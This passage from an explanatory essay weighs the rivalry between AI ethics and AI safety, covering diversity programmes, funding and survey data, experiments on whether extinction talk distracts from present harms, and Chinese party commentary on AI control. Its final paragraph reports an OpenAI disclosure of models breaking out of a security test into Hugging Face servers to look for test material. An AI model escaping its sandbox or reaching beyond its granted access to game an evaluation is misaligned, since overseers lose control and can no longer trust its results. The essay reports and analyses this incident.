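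Selection in admissions doesn't look like the main cause now. Women pass MATS's assessment at much the same rate as men, and their share of its applicants is now well above the 20% in the author's example, though some of them apply for governance work and come from other subjects. The remaining explanations are that older, more male cohorts fill the senior posts and that women may leave sooner. Between 2016 and 2018, the movement's London group found that women were as likely as men to come to one event but less likely to come back.

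Another commenter claimed that fairness and high impact can't both be achieved, and cited a theorem about scoring people. The theorem concerns three conditions for a fair score: it means the same thing for every group, qualified people have the same average score in every group, and so do unqualified people. No score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. The theorem therefore forces a choice between definitions of a fair score, but it has no bearing on whether a field can advertise more widely and find good people it would have missed.

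### What organisations tried

AI safety researchers and effective altruists have made many efforts to diversify. Magnify Mentoring began in 2019 to support women, non-binary and trans people, and in 2023 it ran a pilot for other groups, including people from poorer countries. Athena, a research mentorship programme for women in AI alignment, started in 2024. Open Philanthropy paid for international students to attend leading American and British universities between 2021 and 2023. Effective altruism conferences were held in Hong Kong and Nairobi in 2016, and later in Latin America, India and the Philippines.

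Some measures had disappointing results. Several organisations hid applicants' names in the early stages of hiring, but this didn't seem to help people from underrepresented groups get through. One kept its hiring rounds open until candidates from these groups met its standard, but dropped the practice because its programmes were struggling without staff. Wise interviewed women who knew four especially homogeneous organisations and said she mostly couldn't tell whether any useful change followed.

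The most encouraging result, published in 2025, was that people who had joined in the year before the 2024 EA Survey were markedly more mixed by race and sex than older members. This is some evidence that recruitment has changed, because newcomers in the 2022 survey showed no such pattern. If the difference arose only because women leave sooner, the newest members would look more balanced in every survey. Many programmes were running at once, so the figures can't show which one was responsible.

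In *Lack of diversity within EA*, one commenter objected to targeted outreach, saying that joining the movement means a large personal sacrifice and that it would be crass to ask black Americans in particular to make it on the grounds that the children whom malaria nets protect are also black. Others replied that the original poster had only asked about representation, that people from marginalised groups can decide for themselves what to give up, and that the movement directs a lot of money on behalf of people unlike its members.

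### Whether the priorities can stay fixed

Someone who wants diversity for the sake of fairness can keep the field's current priorities. A hiring panel that overlooks a good candidate because she is a woman wrongs her, whatever the job. Someone who wants diversity for the sake of talent can keep them too, because if good alignment researchers are going unnoticed in Manila or Nairobi, finding them serves the existing goal.

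If the field wants diversity to correct its errors, however, it can't promise in advance to keep its priorities, because newcomers might notice that it has ranked the dangers wrongly. Letting them correct its methods and forecasts while keeping the goal would still be worth something, but the critics' complaint is about the goal.

MATS's recruitment shows how hard this is in practice. In 2023 it advertised more widely, including on a popular YouTube channel, but its organisers thought it would be bad to accept people who weren't mainly motivated by existential risk. They might go on to make AI more powerful, or take a place from someone more committed. That's a sensible policy for a fellowship with few places, but it makes agreement among the fellows weak evidence that the priorities are right. Suppose 100 people from varied backgrounds hear the case for AI risk and 40 accept it. If only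 those 40 get in, a survey of the field will find unanimous agreement.

A commenter under *Democratising Risk* asked, reasonably, whether it is acceptable for an animal rights funder to prefer applicants who care about animals. Another user worried that a funder who starts by requiring applicants to accept a premise may end up requiring them to accept its conclusions too. An organisation can keep its priorities without much harm if people who reject them can find money and an audience elsewhere, but that may not be possible when a few funders support most of a field. MacAskill offered to pay for criticism, but the movement's own funders would still choose the critics.

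Influential people also need a reason to listen. The AI safety executive in the November 2025 thread wrote that arguing on the forum about basic beliefs, such as how likely an AI takeover is, usually didn't feel worth the time, and preferred to discuss what follows from those beliefs. Any one researcher can reasonably choose this, but if most senior people do, more varied recruits will have little chance to change their minds.

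MATS compared the research interests of 719 men and women who applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, skewed most towards men. AI governance skewed most towards women, and cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people, also skewed towards women. So a field with more women might well put more of its effort into policy and less into the inner workings of models.

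MATS suggests that what people had studied may explain the pattern, since men are the majority in physics and software engineering and women in the humanities. If so, recruiting more men from the humanities might shift interests far more than recruiting more women from physics. The data cover only sex, not race, class or nationality, and they record what applicants said interested them, not what they went on to do. The main limitation is that everyone in the sample had already applied to an AI safety programme and was choosing from its list of topics. Anyone who thought police software or exploited data workers mattered more had little reason to apply.

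## The reply that the two concerns need not compete

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) wrote in Vox that the battle between AI ethics and AI alignment "doesn't have to exist". Her article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, appeared in August 2022, three months before Gebru's essay in Wired. One of her examples of bias is a system that refuses a woman a credit limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. Piper treats alignment as the same problem on a terrifying scale, because in both cases society gives decisions to systems that it can't always audit and that lawmakers don't know how to regulate.

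She compares the two camps with climate researchers. People who study today's heat waves and people who project the worst case for the next century don't bitterly condemn each other. She blames scarce attention for the bitterness between the camps in AI.

Piper's article answers the charge that fear of extinction pushes present harms aside, but it doesn't address the charge about membership and never mentions the researchers' race or sex. Piper comes from the community the critics describe. Vox's *The beliefs AI is built on* introduces "Good Robot", a four-part podcast featuring her, about the ideologies of the people who fund and build AI. According to *The TED AI Show*, StationLM's guide to one episode, she discovered rationalism at 15 through Harry Potter fan fiction.

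An EA Forum user disputed her reasoning in a post with the same title, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. The user argued that the fields have little in common, because a biased model does limited harm while a misaligned and far more capable system could take nearly any action. The user also thought climate change was a poor comparison, since it has known remedies, moves slowly and threatens extinction only in unlikely scenarios, whereas catastrophe is, in the user's view, the default outcome if someone builds advanced AI. The user still agreed that the camps should cooperate, and thought Google's firing of Gebru should alarm alignment researchers, because a company that wouldn't accept restraint over a problem as familiar as racism would be even less likely to accept it over a stranger one.

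The climate comparison has another problem. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, points out that hardly anyone cares about the present effects of climate change while doubting the future ones, whereas many people take that position on AI. Climate researchers mostly agree about what is coming, so they can share a field peacefully more easily than people who disagree about it.

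Still, people can support the same measure for different reasons. An essay in Time recommends independent audits of AI labs. Such audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system evading human control. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare want oversight at every major stage from design to deployment, and argue that both kinds of harm require it. Aaronson has wished for one field that covers every worry about AI, and Häggström calls for an alliance. But some policies reduce one danger and worsen the other. Restricting the most powerful models to a few companies might slow a reckless race, but it would also concentrate power in the companies that AI ethicists trust least.

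### Is attention a fixed pool?

The critics claim that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI labs of producing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, made a similar point about money and legislators' time. The argument has also come from within the industry. Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) list Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, beside Gebru as someone who makes it.

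Few people who make the claim explain how the crowding out happens. Blake Richards and three colleagues do in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, where they argue that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Grunewald accepts that attention is finite, but replies that worry about extinction could draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI.

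Häggström describes two simple models. In one, a fixed amount of attention goes to the societal effects of AI, so any attention AI safety gains is taken from AI ethics. In the other, interest in safety makes the whole subject look more important, and some of the new interest goes to ethics. Suppose AI ethics has 80 units of attention and AI safety has 20. If the total stays at 100 and safety rises to 40, ethics falls to 60. If the total grows to 150 and safety takes 50, ethics rises to 100.

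In that second case, however, the share going to ethics has fallen from 80% to 67%. A defender would be right that ethics gained, but so would a critic who said that somebody else now sets more of the agenda. Most of the evidence is about whether ethics gained.

While preparing his essay, Häggström also found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention. He based this on his reading of the literature rather than a count. A side that was already getting more attention would also have less reason to complain.

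### What happened after the open letters

Grunewald looked at what happened to AI ethics after spring 2023, when the pause letter and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk put the subject in the news. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the existential risk camp.

Grunewald started with policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month is evidence that the two concerns do compete. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that present harms were best handled through existing national and international processes. Grunewald finds this reasonable, though a critic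 could answer that the dispute is about who has the power to decide what deserves a summit.

He then used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations linked to present harms, allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of them he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. For each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. This is weak evidence, as he admits, because other causes could have moved the searches. The same model also gives the implausible result that interest in existential risk slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

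The funding figures are more informative. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much a year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations decide slowly, so the August grants may reflect opinions formed before the letters. ChatGPT had also drawn more attention to AI in general, and nobody knows how much funding AI ethics would have received that year without talk of extinction. Grunewald's figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but the rise might have been larger without that talk.

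His comparison is also little evidence of what AI safety's donors would have funded instead. The effective altruists among them might have bought malaria nets or paid for work on pandemics. If so, most of the present harms that lose funding to AI safety may be unrelated to AI. Gebru's complaint that longtermism draws money away from people who need it now would still hold, but the narrower complaint about AI ethics would not.

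### What experiments found

In a study for a course on AI safety, Friedrich asked 82 students about both kinds of risk. According to the abstract in BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, students first prompted to think about AI safety gave more support to solving problems of AI ethics. Their support for policies against AI bias was 0.23 standard deviations higher. Neither prompt reduced students' concern about bias or safety on any of his measures. The two concerns were also positively correlated, at 0.28. With only 82 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, so the study is good evidence against a strong rivalry between the two concerns among students but supports little beyond that.

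The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a far larger test for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the prose the same across topics.

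The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI's risks, ratings of immediate harms should have dropped.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about extinction | P-value, adjusted for many tests |
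|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

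Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The one decrease came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact. A critic would predict this result, since a bigger disaster could make a smaller one look trivial, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But the drop was probably noise, since it disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random.

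*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself, quoted by the University of Zurich, says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her participants read five headlines once, while the critics describe years of coverage. Participants were also free to rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose.

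A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A better test would track legislators' calendars or grant budgets for several years and compare places where extinction became a political topic with places where it didn't.

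### Who else worries

If the fear of extinction is a product of one social circle, it should be rare outside that circle. Four surveys of Americans, reported in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, found that awareness of existential risk from AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. The post describes the method as rough, because some participants didn't take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. People can also be aware of the risk without believing in it, although the surveys did find an appreciable minority who were concerned. Even half of 24% would be tens of millions of people, far more than a Bay Area subculture could account for.

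When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, about 17% chose AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. Hoes and Gilardi found that participants considered AI less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. But participants rated the impact of the two harms about equally, which suggests that many of them weren't picturing everyone dying.

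Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the demographic claim directly. They tried messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about more immediate matters, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, raised concern more. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

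That result is awkward for critics who think concern about extinction appeals to privileged people because nothing else threatens them. They would expect at least one group to respond more to extinction than to other themes, and none did. It is also awkward for AI safety researchers who say they speak for humanity, because the danger they worry about most moved every group least. But the test doesn't measure how many people think the danger is real, since a message can fail to move people who believe it. Nor does it show that every group is equally concerned, because men and women, or rich and poor, could rate the danger quite differently and still all rank it last.

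The clearest case of concern outside the West comes from the Chinese Communist Party. On 16 November 2026, its theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop goals people don't expect and could even threaten human survival.

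Qing Yuan, writing in a party journal in Beijing, isn't part of the group that Gebru and Torres describe. Häggström reports that Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project. Qing Yuan shares part of the critics' complaint, citing World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in the industry. But as a remedy, Qing Yuan proposes more computing power and training for poorer countries, along with rules to keep AI under human control.

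The essay also puts the two concerns side by side. It lists deepfakes, algorithmic bias, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then gives one sentence to the threat to survival, which it introduces as more alarming still. That threat isn't at the top of its programme, since Qing Yuan wants countries to start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health, before moving on to harder ones. The essay's publication in a party journal shows what officials are prepared to print, but not what the Chinese public fears. It also serves Chinese policy by criticising export controls and promoting a new international AI organisation in Shanghai.

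The worry about losing control of AI didn't arise independently in China. In July 2026 Qiushi's website ran a commentary by 钟言 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, "Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"). It retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the earth into paperclips, and cites Elon Musk's warnings and Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control completely. It also reports the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Western readers hear from these same few people, so the commentary adds little independent support.

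But Zhong Yan was writing about an event that OpenAI had just disclosed, in which its models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material about the test. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who bursts out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong Yan has a political motive for taking the break-in seriously, since the commentary uses it to criticise America's market-led approach to AI, but a reader can assess OpenAI's disclosure without having heard of Bostrom.
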